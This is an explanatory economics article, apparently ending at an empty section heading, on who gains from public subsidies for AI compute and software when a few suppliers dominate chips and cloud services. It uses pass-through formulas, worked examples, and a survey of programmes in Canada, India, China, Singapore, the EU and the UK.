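# Who gains from public subsidies for AI adoption when chips and cloud services come from a few suppliers

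## Why the recipient of a subsidy may not be the one who gains

Governments use vouchers, refunds and grants to pay part of what many businesses and researchers spend on software, cloud services and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Economists use the term "subsidy incidence" for how buyers, suppliers and others share the gain from such a payment once prices have adjusted. Incidence matters especially in AI because a few firms supply the main inputs, and they may be able to charge more when their customers have public money to spend.

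Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small firm rents a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, for €2 an hour. It uses 1,000 hours a month whatever the price, and the government refunds half the bill. If the price stays at €2, the firm's monthly cost falls from €2,000 to €1,000 and the firm keeps the whole benefit. If the cloud provider raises its price to €2.60, the firm pays €2,600, gets €1,300 back, and is €700 a month better off than before the scheme. The provider receives €600 more for the same hours, and the government pays €1,300 instead of the €1,000 it had budgeted. At a price of €4, the firm would pay €2,000 after the refund, the same as before the scheme, and the provider would gain the entire refund even though the government paid it to the firm.

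There are few direct measurements of this kind for AI programmes. Economists rely mostly on models, or on evidence from markets such as fuel, housing and farmland, where researchers have studied prices for much longer.

### The basic terms

The recipient of a subsidy may gain less from it than others do. Lotterman (1996) gives an example in *Cui Bono?*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 1972 the US government paid grain-trading companies the difference between what grain cost them at home and the lower price at which they sold it to the Soviet Union. The traders received the money, but Lotterman judges that Soviet consumers and the Soviet government gained far more from the subsidy.

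The pass-through rate is the fall in the price a buyer pays, after the subsidy, divided by the amount of the subsidy. In the cloud example, the firm's cost per hour falls by €0.70 on a subsidy of €1.30, a pass-through rate of about 54%. The price that the provider receives, €2.60, is the list price. Fuel tax cuts provide measured examples, since a tax cut affects prices much as a subsidy does. *The distributional consequences of tax pass-through* (Frondel, Thiel and Vance, 2026) compared daily prices at German and French filling stations during Germany's three-month tax cut of 2022. On average, filling stations passed on 96% of the cut for diesel and 82% for petrol, but by the last month the rates had dropped to 46% and 74%. When Germany cut fuel tax again in 2026, by nearly 17 cents a litre, drivers received about 12 cents of it on diesel and 15 to 16 on petrol, according to the Ifo Institute's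 estimates in The Munich Eye's *Ifo Study Finds Fuel Tax Cut Largely Passed to Drivers*. Pass-through rates therefore vary between markets and over time, and a rate measured early can overstate how much of a subsidy reaches buyers.

Capture is the part of the gain that goes to a supplier or input owner whom the programme's designers did not mean to help. The familiar worry with housing allowances is that the state helps tenants with the rent and landlords then raise it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *The incidence of housing allowances* cites several studies from 2006 to 2013 in which landlords ended up with more than half of the allowance, and later ones that found smaller effects. *The curious incidence of rent subsidies* (2019) used a cut in British entitlements that affected about a million households, and found that tenants bore about 90% of the cut in the short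 run, so landlords hardly lowered their rents. This is consistent with landlords having captured little of the subsidy, though rents may also take longer to adjust.

Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity that people demand or supply when the price changes by one per cent. Lotterman gives the example of the luxury tax on yachts that the United States introduced in 1990. Wealthy buyers had other ways to spend their leisure money, so they bought used boats or none at all. Sales of large new boats collapsed, and many boatbuilding workers lost their jobs. The buyers escaped most of the tax because their demand was elastic. Cowen and Tabarrok's Macmillan textbook summarises this rule as "elasticity = escape". When a competitive market is subsidised, the less elastic side keeps more of the money. A cloud provider with no spare GPUs this year is on the less elastic side.

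Two other terms describe why a supplier might be able to keep a subsidy. Market power is a supplier's ability to keep its price above the cost of one more unit. A motorway café has it because the next place to eat is half an hour away. Scarcity rent is extra income to the owner of an input whose supply cannot grow quickly, and it can arise even under full competition. Farmland is the classic case, and Lotterman traces the reasoning to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. When the US government supported crop prices, the most efficient farmers found that farming paid well and bid against one another for land. Because the acreage was fixed, rents and land prices rose.

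The difference matters for policy because more competitors would lower the price of a café sandwich, but only more land, or less demand for it, would lower the rent. The price of a scarce AI chip can include both income from limited competition and income from scarcity, and a buyer cannot tell from the bill alone how much of each it contains.

### Who is paid, who gains, and whether the spending is worthwhile

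Public discussion of subsidies often treats these three questions as one. In economic theory, who receives the payment makes no difference to who gains, under fairly general conditions. Suppose the government pays a fixed subsidy of €1 for each GPU-hour. If it pays the firm, the firm can afford a list price €1 higher than before. If it pays the provider, the provider can accept a list price €1 lower. Either way, the firm has the same net cost and the provider has the same total income. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, trace this principle, which they state for taxes, to work by Fleeming Jenkin in 1871–72 and show that it holds for a monopolist as well as for competing sellers. Ruffle, in *Tax and subsidy incidence equivalence theories*, tested it in laboratory markets for both taxes and subsidies and found strong support where the market was large enough. Ruffle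 also notes that policymakers and the public often confuse who legally pays a tax or receives a subsidy with who bears the burden or gets the benefit.

A rule that only small businesses may receive vouchers determines who is paid but not who gains. A supplier's revenue does not show how much it gains either. A chip company that sells an extra €10 million of hardware under a public programme gains less than €10 million, because the hardware costs something to make. A supplier with market power can gain without raising its price, because it sells each additional unit for more than that unit costs to supply. The combined gains of buyers and suppliers can therefore exceed what the government spent on a small subsidy, and a large gain for the supplier does not by itself mean that buyers lost out.

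Whether a subsidy is worthwhile is a separate question from who gains. Taxpayers bear the cost, and the Macmillan textbook notes that subsidies also cause inefficient trade, in which goods are worth less to the buyer than they cost to produce. A government has to weigh this against the wider benefits it hopes for, such as faster learning or new research. Much depends on how many purchases buyers would not have made without the subsidy. A scheme could pass every euro through to small firms and still be poor value if those firms would have bought the same cloud hours anyway.

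*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a government subsidy to an AI developer for compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run an AI model. It predicts that consumers gain from the subsidy even though the developer receives it. However, the subsidy is a cost-effective way to help consumers only when the costs of compute and data preparation are low enough. These predictions are based on the paper's assumptions, not on observed prices.

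### The chain of suppliers behind an AI purchase

The cloud provider in the example buys chips from a company that pays another firm to manufacture them. Any of these firms may raise its price when demand goes up. The map below draws mainly on the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

| Stage | What it sells | Who buys it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment and design software | Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon; programs for designing and checking circuits | Chip factories; chip designers | ASML; Cadence, Synopsys |
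| Chip fabrication and memory | Manufacturing to other firms' designs; memory chips | Chip designers and server makers | TSMC, Samsung; SK Hynix, Micron |
| Chip design | GPUs and other AI chips, often inside complete systems | Server makers and cloud providers | Nvidia, AMD |
| Cloud providers | Compute, by the hour or under longer contracts | Model developers, application firms, other businesses | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, CoreWeave |
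| Model developers | Use of a trained model, usually for a fee | Application firms and other businesses | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral |
| Application firms | Finished software with AI inside | Adopting businesses | Notion, GitHub |
| Adopting businesses | Their ordinary goods and services | Their customers | A law firm, a parts manufacturer |

A business that subscribes to an AI writing tool pays an application firm, which pays a model developer, which pays for compute, and so on back to the makers of lithography machines. If the business competes hard for its own customers, it may pass some of the subsidy on to them as lower prices.

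A single company can span several rows. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out compute and develops models. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, describe large technology companies extending into every layer, including training data, which they count as a separate layer. The gain from a subsidy can therefore move from one stage to another inside one company, with no outside price to show it.

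Some of the possible winners do not appear in the table because they sell to several stages. Data centres need electricity, and the OECD cites evidence from the UK competition authority that energy is their largest running cost and that a lack of reliable supply can delay new sites. Land with a power connection and enough water for cooling is scarce, much like good farmland. Some skills are scarce too. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews to report a particular shortage of people who can network large numbers of chips and tune the software that runs on them. If a subsidy leads more firms to compete for these people, part of it may go into their salaries.

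Memory prices in 2026 showed how higher costs at one stage of supply can raise prices at the next. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that the increase applies to systems shipped from early 2027, and *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes it to the cost of memory. At the next stage, the French cloud company OVHcloud raised some prices by as much as 87% because of component costs (Sayer, 2026, *Grand prix*). These increases passed costs on to customers and were not caused by subsidies. Capture would work in the opposite direction, with the gain from a customer's subsidy passing back to the owner of whatever is scarce.

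### The claim that suppliers take much of the money

Concentrated suppliers may end up with a large part of what governments spend on AI adoption. Davies and Vipra make this argument most clearly. They warn that vouchers for commercial compute carry a "risk of simply subsidising incumbent companies", and that buying or subsidising AI hardware can channel public funds to firms that already dominate the market. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) makes a similar point about the national AI infrastructure that Nvidia's chief executive has urged on the UK, which Dale expects to consist largely of Nvidia's chips. Both are informed judgements, and neither work measures how prices responded to a subsidy. Davies and Vipra base theirs on documents and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. Dale's point concerns only who makes the sale, which does not establish who gains.

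The stronger claim holds only if the subsidy raises demand, either supply cannot expand or firms with market power set its price, prices can move freely, and new suppliers are slow to enter the market.

Suppliers are likely to raise prices in response to a subsidy only if it increases demand enough for them to notice. Vouchers for a few hundred small firms in one country add almost nothing to worldwide demand for GPU-hours, so they are unlikely to change a global list price. A large programme could raise prices, and so could a small one if the supplier can quote voucher holders a separate price. A grant that a firm may spend on anything raises demand for compute less than a refund tied to its cloud bill.

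Either scarcity or market power can let suppliers capture part of a subsidy through higher prices. The OECD notes that the most advanced chip factories take years to build, so the number of chips available this year is nearly fixed and extra demand raises their price. Even where capacity is plentiful, a supplier with few rivals may find it profitable to charge more, because subsidised customers pay only part of any increase. The size of this effect depends on the shape of the demand curve.

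There is good evidence that AI prices can rise quickly. The cloud company Nebius announced increases of 17% to 21% for renting selected Nvidia GPUs from October 2026, its second round of increases in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. Even a signed contract may offer limited protection. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports increases months after contracts were signed, which financial firms paid because the compute was worth it to them. These cases show that sellers can raise prices in response to a subsidy, but not that they would, since shortage and surging private demand drove these increases. Where a government has fixed the price in advance, suppliers can't raise it and can gain only by selling more, if at all.

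Slow entry lets a high price last. Only ASML has managed to sell the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest chips require. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe weaker barriers later in the supply chain, where programmers have built their work around Nvidia's CUDA software and cloud customers face fees for moving their data elsewhere. They find the market for AI models more open to new competitors, although only a handful of firms produce the leading ones. The four conditions may therefore hold at one stage of the chain but not at the next.

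### The main counterclaims

One reply to the capture claim is that competition makes suppliers pass the subsidy on to their customers. If several cloud providers have spare machines and a voucher works with all of them, a provider that raises its price loses the customer. The German fuel figures show that sellers who are free to keep a subsidy may still be unable to, at least while drivers are watching prices. The reply is weaker where the competing sellers all depend on one scarce input. Ten cloud providers may undercut one another until their margins are thin, but the gain will then go to the makers of the chips they all need.

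The other reply is that suppliers do profit, but high profits fund new factories and data centres and give other companies a reason to build them, which lowers prices later. The OECD reports that capital spending by the largest technology companies is accelerating, but it does not attribute this to subsidies, and companies facing strong private demand might have built as much without them. A two-year voucher scheme may also end before a factory it helped to justify makes any chips, in which case the benefit would go to later buyers rather than the firms that held the vouchers.

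Theory alone cannot settle which of these positions is right. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a subsidy for using an AI model and derives opposite results from the same equations. A small subsidy can leave the developers, the application firm and consumers all better off. But if the developer had been keeping its fee low to build up use of its model, a subsidy can lead it to drop that strategy and raise the fee by more than the subsidy, so that the application firm pays more than it did before.

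## Tracing where the public money enters

The small firm in the earlier example got half its cloud bill back from the government. Other programmes pay the supplier, cut the firm's taxes, or build a public supercomputer and give away time on it. These differences affect which prices can change, so an analysis of who gains begins with the programme's rules.

### What to record

Tracing a subsidy starts with identifying who receives the payment and which price it could change. In theory, who receives the payment does not affect who gains, but it does affect who holds the evidence. If the firm claims a refund, its invoices show the list price before and after the scheme began, but if the supplier deducts the subsidy from the bill and claims it back, the supplier holds the records. Which price could change depends on what the subsidy covers. A refund for GPU-hours could affect the hourly price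 of compute, while a tax deduction for any AI spending could also raise consultants' fees.

The eligibility rules help show how much demand the scheme could add. They also show whether a supplier can identify subsidised customers and quote them a separate price. A short list of qualifying suppliers weakens the competition that would otherwise hold prices down.

The form of the subsidy also affects who pays when a supplier raises its price. A per-unit subsidy stays the same, whereas a percentage subsidy grows with the price, so the government bears part of the increase. A cap can shift that part back to the firm. Suppose a scheme refunds half of a firm's first €100,000 of cloud spending. A firm that spends €150,000 already receives the maximum of €50,000, so the subsidy works like a lump sum and the firm pays the full cost of any extra hour of computing and of any price rise.

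Finally, an analyst needs to know how much money the programme has paid out, which can be far less than its announced budget. The UK's Help to Grow: Digital scheme is an extreme case. Under the terms in the UK government's *Help to Grow Digital apply to become a vendor*, a small firm could get up to £5,000 towards half the cost of approved software. The vendor took the discount off the bill and reclaimed it from the scheme's administrator. The scheme was designed for 100,000 firms, according to the government's *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow Digital scheme*. Computing's *Why did 'Help to Grow Digital' fail?* reports that it issued 1,377 vouchers in just over a year, of which firms redeemed 830. Even at £5,000 each, the redeemed vouchers would have cost only £4.15 million. A ministerial letter, UK Parliament's *Help to Grow Digital Correction PQ191588* (2024), gives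 initial budgets of £20 million and £72 million for the scheme's two financial years. An analyst who used those budgets to estimate the scheme's effect on prices would have assumed far more subsidised demand than there was.

### The main types of programme

The table groups programmes by the point at which money enters the market. A government can use several types at once, as Canada does.

| Type of support | Example | Who is paid | Price that could respond | Main terms |
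|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of part of a bill | Canada's AI Compute Access Fund | The firm that bought the compute | Cloud compute | Up to 80% or 50% of eligible costs, depending on the provider |
| Voucher | UK's Help to Grow: Digital (closed in 2023) | The software vendor | Software subscriptions | Half the cost, up to £5,000; approved products only |
| Extra tax deduction | Singapore's Enterprise Innovation Scheme | The firm, through a lower tax bill | AI products and services | Deduction of 400% of spending, on up to S$50,000 a year |
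| Subsidy on a tendered price | IndiaAI Mission's compute scheme | Cloud providers chosen by tender | The price that providers bid | Up to 40% of the tendered price |
| Public computing site | The EU's AI Factories | Operators and builders of public supercomputers | Chips and complete systems | Free time for start-ups and small firms whose applications succeed |
| Support for private capacity | Canada's data-centre funding | Data-centre projects | Chips, construction and power | Up to C$700 million in total |
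| Discount funded by suppliers | UK's SME Technology Adoption Accelerator | Nobody, as far as the discounts are concerned | The supplier's price once the discount ends | Up to 95% off for a limited period |

### Canada's AI Compute Access Fund

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, runs the fund, which initially offered up to C$300 million to firms buying compute. When applications opened, the Government of Canada (2025) listed it with two other large commitments: up to C$700 million for data centres and up to C$705 million for a public supercomputer. On 26 November 2026 the government added C$700 million to the fund, for a total of C$1 billion. The new money comes from the national AI strategy published in June, as Stan (2026) notes in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*, so adding the two announcements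 together would count it twice. It is separate from the C$700 million for data centres and from the C$700 million regional programme for AI adoption and commercialisation described in EconoTimes' *Canada Opens Prairie Access to Expanded C$700 Million AI Program* (2026).

The expansion changed the rates as well as the budget. In the first phase, according to ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), the fund covered up to two-thirds of eligible costs with a Canadian provider and up to half with a provider abroad, and spending abroad was to lose its eligibility from April 2027. A multinational company counted as Canadian if it had a registered Canadian entity and kept the infrastructure and data in the country, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Canada could attract the same subsidy as a Canadian-owned rival.

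The share of compute costs that Canada subsidises now depends on who owns the provider. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) puts the new rates at up to 80% for compute from a "sovereign, Canadian-owned" provider and up to 50% otherwise. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the higher rate requires a provider to be owned, operated and governed in Canada, while the lower rate applies to other eligible providers based there. On that reading, the subsidy for using a foreign-owned data centre in Canada has fallen from two-thirds to half.

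The gap between the rates gives Canadian-owned providers room to charge more. On a project with C$3 million of eligible costs, a firm would have paid C$1 million itself under the old terms. It now pays C$600,000 if it uses a Canadian-owned provider and C$1.5 million if it uses a foreign-owned one. A firm that looked only at its own cost would prefer the Canadian-owned provider until that provider's price reached two and a half times the foreign-owned provider's. This calculation uses the maximum rates, so it shows only how much protection the rules could give. Canadian-owned providers may still undercut one another, and the fund's limits would reduce the subsidy on a very large bill.

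The number of providers that qualify for the 80% rate therefore matters. The first-phase guide sets criteria that recipients must show their provider meets, but it doesn't list approved companies. An analyst would have to build the list from recipients' contracts and then find out which of those providers had spare GPUs.

The government intends Canadian-owned providers to gain something. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said that by steering firms towards them, "we are also helping create the demand that supports investment" in Canadian infrastructure. Higher profits at a Canadian-owned cloud company would therefore not clearly count as capture, but it would be capture if the company's chip supplier then raised its prices and took those profits.

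The recipients are mostly companies that make AI software, rather than businesses that buy it. They must be developing AI products or services, have fewer than 500 employees, and either earn revenue or have raised a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* page says that first-phase applicants also needed a plan for bringing the product to market. If the subsidy lowers these companies' costs, their customers gain only if the companies cut prices or offer something better.

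Several rules in the first-phase guide bear directly on prices:

- Projects had to have eligible costs of between C$100,000 and C$5 million, and the expanded fund keeps these limits. At the new rates the largest possible payment is C$4 million with a Canadian-owned provider and C$2.5 million with another. A company whose compute bill runs above C$5 million gets nothing towards the excess.
- The firm paid its provider first and claimed the money afterwards. ISED confirmed the amount when it made its offer, so a firm whose provider later raised the price might have had to absorb the increase, even though the subsidy was a percentage.
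- The fund covered storage and some licences as well as compute, but excluded support plans and data transfer fees. A provider could respond by charging less for support and more for compute. Because transfer fees were excluded, firms also got no help with the cost of moving their data to a cheaper rival.
- Applicants needed a compute contract, either signed or in progress. A signed contract may protect a firm from a sudden price rise, but it also suggests that the firm would have bought some of the compute anyway.
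- Support from all levels of government could add up to 100% of eligible costs. A firm that reached that limit would have had little reason to care what its provider charged.

The headline rate can also overstate the subsidy, because ISED could make its contribution repayable. A repayable contribution is closer to a loan, and the firm benefits mainly by avoiding interest and risk. ISED reserved non-repayable money for projects with strong benefits to Canada, and could waive some repayments if a firm reached agreed milestones.

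The sums committed so far are small. The Government of Canada (2026) announced C$66 million for 44 projects in May and more than C$52 million for another 45 companies in November. Together, these awards come to about C$1.3 million per company and 12% of the enlarged fund. Spending on this scale matters more for a few Canadian-owned cloud companies than for the world price of GPUs, especially once the 80% rate applies. The first call under the new terms, for health and life sciences, accepts full proposals until 4 January 2027, so there are no prices under those terms to measure yet.

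### Vouchers, tendered prices and tax deductions in Asia

Chinese cities offer refunds much like Canada's. Beijing has offered 100 million RMB a year to cover up to 30% of firms' compute costs. In late 2024, Shenzhen announced up to 500 million RMB a year in "training vouchers" for organisations that rent compute to train large models. The vouchers cover up to half the value of a contract, or 60% for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million RMB per recipient. These figures are upper limits, so actual spending may be lower, and cities often revise the terms. The effect on prices likely depends partly on where firms can use the vouchers. They could raise local prices if only local data centres qualify, but this is less likely if providers across China do, because one city's extra demand would be spread over a very large market.

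India sought to lower suppliers' prices before subsidising users. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme approved in 2024, the government invited cloud companies to bid and asked them to match the lowest price offered for each type of chip. It then pays up to 40% of that price for eligible users. In the first tender, the average price was about ₹116 per GPU-hour in January 2025, so a user with the full subsidy would pay roughly ₹70. While the tendered price holds, this percentage subsidy works like a fixed payment per GPU-hour, because a provider cannot increase it by charging more. Providers can still gain by selling more hours, or by bidding higher from the start if they expect subsidised demand and few competitors.

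Singapore uses tax deductions to subsidize ordinary firms that adopt AI. Its 2026 budget extended the Enterprise Innovation Scheme to AI spending, so firms can deduct 400% of up to S$50,000 a year for the 2027 and 2028 tax years. At the 17% corporate tax rate, a firm that spends the full S$50,000 can deduct S$200,000 and save S$34,000 in tax. An ordinary deduction would have saved S$8,500, so the extra support is S$25,500, or 51% of the spending. A firm with little taxable profit gets less.

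A tax deduction is harder for a software supplier to target than a voucher, because the customer claims it months after the purchase and the supplier may not know whether the customer has enough profit to use it. However, a deduction open to most profitable firms can raise demand across the market, which gives suppliers a reason to raise the list price for everyone. The cap limits this effect, because a large company that already spends more than S$50,000 a year gets no further help to buy more.

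### Public computing sites

A government can also provide compute directly. The EU's AI Factories give start-ups and small businesses free time on public supercomputers, along with technical help. Users pay nothing for the hours, so no cloud provider can respond by raising the price of those hours. If firms want more time than the machines can supply, some have to wait or are rejected, and the gain goes to those whose applications succeed.

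Public money still reaches private suppliers when the government buys the machine, as with Canada's new supercomputer. ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* allots about C$890 million over seven financial years from 2026–27 to design, build and run it. According to Mondaq, universities, colleges and non-profit organisations may apply for the money, as may consortia that they lead, which may include companies. A chip maker can gain without applying, because the winning applicant will need to buy AI chips in a market with few sellers.

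Public computing capacity affects prices differently from a refund because it adds supply. In *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026), Nichols describes smaller AI start-ups being crowded out as companies compete for compute. New public machines could ease that shortage and put downward pressure on commercial cloud prices, but they also add to demand for chips, which pushes chip prices up.

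### The UK's discounts from suppliers

The discounts in the UK's newest programme appear to come from the suppliers, although to customers they resemble a subsidy. On 1 December 2026 the government launched the SME Technology Adoption Accelerator, which brings together offers from 17 technology and finance companies for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) describes the package as support from the companies and mentions no public payment for the discounts.

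Public money does support the programme in other ways. The government set up the partnership, promotes the offers on its own website, and provides a free cyber-security service for small firms alongside the programme. It is less clear whether public money supports Lloyds' AI and data apprenticeships. The department calls them "fully funded" without naming the funder, while Faisal (2026) says in *UK Gives Small Firms Free AI Training and 95% Discounts* that Lloyds is paying. Large employers in England can pass some of their apprenticeship levy, a payroll charge that funds training, to smaller firms, so levy money might help fund the apprenticeships.

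The value of a discount depends on how long it lasts. Xero offers up to 95% off its accounting software for six months, and Intuit offers 75% off QuickBooks for 12 months. Love Ballymena's *Northern Ireland's small businesses offered free AI training and discounts* (2026) reports that Sage offers 90% off for 10 months. If list prices do not change and the customer stays for a full year, Xero's offer saves the least over that year despite having the highest rate, at up to 47.5% compared with 75% for each of the other two.

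A supplier can have good commercial reasons to pay for such an offer. Serving one more user of existing software costs little, and a firm that has put its accounts into one system may be reluctant to move them. The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce (2025), an industry-led group that advised the government, lists high switching and adoption costs among the barriers small firms face. In an invented example, software costs £30 a month and the supplier takes 95% off for six months, giving up £171 per customer. If a quarter of those customers then stay for two years at full price, the supplier earns an average of £180 in later revenue for each customer who took the offer. The discount's real cost is lower than £171 per customer if many customers would not have bought the software without it.

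The companies also gain from the government's endorsement, which may reach firms that ignore ordinary advertising. Several of them helped shape the idea. People from Xero, Sage, Intuit and Lloyds sat on the taskforce, whose first recommendation was a public-private initiative on technology adoption. Small firms can still benefit from the offers. A firm that leaves before the full price applies keeps the whole discount, although it has spent time learning the system.

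The UK could still add a public subsidy. The taskforce found mixed evidence on which kinds of financial support work best and asked the government to review that evidence. According to techUK's *Industry led SME Digital Adoption Taskforce release final report*, the government agreed to build on the existing evidence. For now, the figures to follow are the price each supplier charges when its discount ends and the number of customers who stay at that price.

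## Calculating the split in a single market

An analyst who knows which price a programme could change, and roughly how much demand it adds, can use simple algebra to make a first estimate of how far that price will move. The estimate is only as accurate as the elasticities used, and the worked examples here use invented figures.

### The rule for a competitive market

Suppose a GPU-hour costs €2 in a market with many competing providers, and the government starts paying €0.10 towards every hour. The elasticity of demand is 1 and the elasticity of supply is 0.25. If the list price stayed at €2, buyers would pay €1.90 and want about 5% more hours, but providers would have no reason to offer more. Buyers therefore bid up the list price until supply matches demand, at €2.08. Buyers then pay €1.98, which is 1% less than before, so they want 1% more hours. Providers receive 4% more per hour, so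 they offer 1% more hours, given the supply elasticity of 0.25. Of the 10-cent subsidy, buyers keep 2 cents and providers get 8.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Write P for the original price, s for the subsidy per unit, ρ (rho) for the pass-through rate, and εD and εS for the elasticities of demand and supply. The buyer's price falls by ρs, so demand grows by εD × ρs/P. The list price rises by (1 − ρ)s, so supply grows by εS × (1 − ρ)s/P. Setting the two equal gives

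ρ = 1 / (1 + εD/εS).

With a demand elasticity of 1, buyers get 20% of the subsidy when the supply elasticity is 0.25 and 80% when it is 4. The split depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities, so an analyst who knows only that one is several times the other can still roughly estimate it.

| Pass-through rate | Demand elasticity 0.5 | Demand elasticity 1 | Demand elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
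| Supply elasticity 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Supply elasticity 0.25 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Supply elasticity 1 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Supply elasticity 4 | 89% | 80% | 67% |

Supply elasticity usually grows with time. Cloud providers that cannot find more GPUs this year may be able to install many more within three years, so a subsidy that goes mostly to suppliers at first may later go mostly to buyers.

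In a competitive market, buyers keep more of the subsidy when their demand is less elastic, because the list price rises only if the subsidy makes people want to buy more. *The incidence of housing allowances* gives an example from Finland, where a 2015 reform raised the monthly allowance for tenants of small flats by about €70 relative to tenants of mid-sized ones. The tenants did not become more likely to choose small flats, perhaps because moving is costly and people often claim the allowance only briefly. Each extra euro of allowance raised rents by only about one cent.

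For each euro the government spends on a small subsidy in a competitive market, buyers gain ρ and suppliers gain 1 − ρ. The ratio of buyers' gains to suppliers' gains is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.25 in the GPU example. With a large subsidy, the elasticities may change as the price moves. Weyl and Fabinger show that the same formula holds if ρ is the average pass-through rate over the whole price change, weighted by the quantity bought at each point.

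### When it matters who receives the payment

The rule gives the same split whether the government pays the buyer or the provider, as long as prices can adjust and the subsidy covers the same purchases in either case.

Contracts can stop prices from adjusting. A firm with a two-year fixed-price contract keeps all of any refund until the contract ends. If the government paid the provider instead, the provider would keep the money for those two years. List prices that a supplier reviews once a year have the same effect for a shorter time. In Finland, landlords typically tie the rent in existing leases to a published index, and only about a fifth of renters move each year. The researchers therefore concentrated on new leases, where any effect on rents should appear first.

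Negotiated prices may also depend on who receives the subsidy. In *Subsidy Incidence in Privately Negotiated Spot Markets*, Rahman, Bastian and colleagues had students bargain in randomly matched pairs over an imaginary good. Sellers paid for production before they bargained and lost whatever they failed to sell. In a competitive market with the same costs and values, buyers and sellers would each have ended up with half of a 20-token subsidy. In the experiment, the recipients kept most of it, unlike in Ruffle's competitive laboratory markets. Only 21% reached sellers through higher prices when buyers received the subsidy, and only 14% reached buyers when sellers received it. Privately negotiated cloud contracts partly resemble this set-up, because a provider cannot store an unused GPU-hour and sell it later. Still, a two-hour experiment in which students traded for tokens is weak evidence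 of how large companies bargain.

Eligibility rules determine which purchases the subsidy covers. Paying a cloud provider €0.10 for every hour it sells costs more and adds more demand than paying small firms €0.10 for every hour they buy, because the provider also sells to large customers. If a rule also limits the choice of supplier, as the top rate in Canada's compute fund does, the relevant supply elasticity is that of the eligible providers alone.

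### Adding market power

The competitive rule assumes that no supplier can choose its own price. Weyl and Fabinger extend it to markets with one or a few suppliers by adding the "conduct parameter", θ (theta), which measures how far suppliers hold the price above cost:

θ = εD × (P − c)/P,

where c is the cost of supplying one more unit. Under perfect competition the price equals that cost, so θ is 0. For a monopolist that maximises its profit, θ is 1. Most markets with a few competing suppliers lie in between. In a standard model that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot, identical firms each decide how much to produce, and θ is 1 divided by the number of firms.

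For a small per-unit subsidy, the ratio of the buyers' gain to the suppliers' gain is

ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ).

The top of the fraction is what buyers gain from each euro of subsidy, through a lower price. The bottom is what suppliers gain, which can be rewritten as (1 − ρ) + θρ. The first part, 1 − ρ, is the rise in the list price, and the second, θρ, is profit on additional purchases. Competitive suppliers earn no such profit, because they sell their last unit at cost. Together, buyers and suppliers gain 1 + θρ, so whenever suppliers have market power, a small subsidy produces private gains that exceed the government's outlay.

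Market power also changes the pass-through rate itself. If θ stays the same as sales grow, the rate is

ρ = 1 / (1 + (εD − θ)/εS + θ/εms).

Here εS measures how much output can grow when the cost of one more unit rises by 1%. If that cost does not rise as output grows, the middle term disappears. The last term reflects the curvature of demand, or how the response to a price cut changes as the price falls. "ms" stands for marginal surplus, the amount existing buyers gain when suppliers cut the price just enough to sell one more unit. εms is the percentage change in quantity that goes with a 1% change in that surplus, and it equals 1 when the demand curve is a straight line. Weyl and Fabinger add a further term for markets where competition strengthens or weakens as the price changes.

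With a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit, the formula simplifies to ρ = 1/(1 + θ). The table applies it to a small per-unit subsidy, using Cournot's model for the cases with several suppliers.

| Number of identical suppliers | θ | Buyers' gain per €1 of subsidy | Suppliers' gain per €1 of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | €0.50 | €1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | €0.67 | €0.67 |
| 4 | 0.25 | €0.80 | €0.40 |
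| 10 | 0.1 | €0.91 | €0.18 |
| Perfect competition | 0 | €1.00 | €0 |

*Competition and Pass-Through* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2019) provides some direct evidence for this pattern from petrol stations on small Greek islands, where drivers cannot realistically fill up elsewhere. In 2010 the Greek government raised fuel duty three times without warning but left the duty on heating oil unchanged. The same stations sold heating oil, so its price served as a comparison. In the first ten days, about 43% of the increase reached customers on islands with a single station, and nearly all of it did on islands with four or more. The monopoly figure is close to the 50% in the table, while the figure for four or more stations is higher than the predicted 80%.

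Other markets do not always follow this pattern. Genakos and Pagliero cite studies of petrol in which pass-through was higher in more concentrated markets, and a study of private Medicare plans in the United States in which more competition raised pass-through. The shape of demand may account for some of these differences. Suppose a monopolist has a constant cost per unit and faces a demand elasticity of 2 at every price. Its most profitable price is always twice its unit cost. A subsidy of €1 per unit works like a €1 cut in unit cost, so the price buyers pay after the subsidy falls by €2 and the list price falls by €1. Buyers then gain about twice as much as the monopolist.

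The curvature of demand for a new product is hard to know, but Weyl and Fabinger offer a starting point. They expect high pass-through for niche products that some customers value far more than others, and lower pass-through for practical products that save everyone about the same amount of money. On that reasoning, a monopolist selling a bookkeeping assistant that saves most small firms a few hours a week would keep more of a subsidy than one selling a specialised design tool that is worth a great deal to a few engineering companies.

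### A monopoly example

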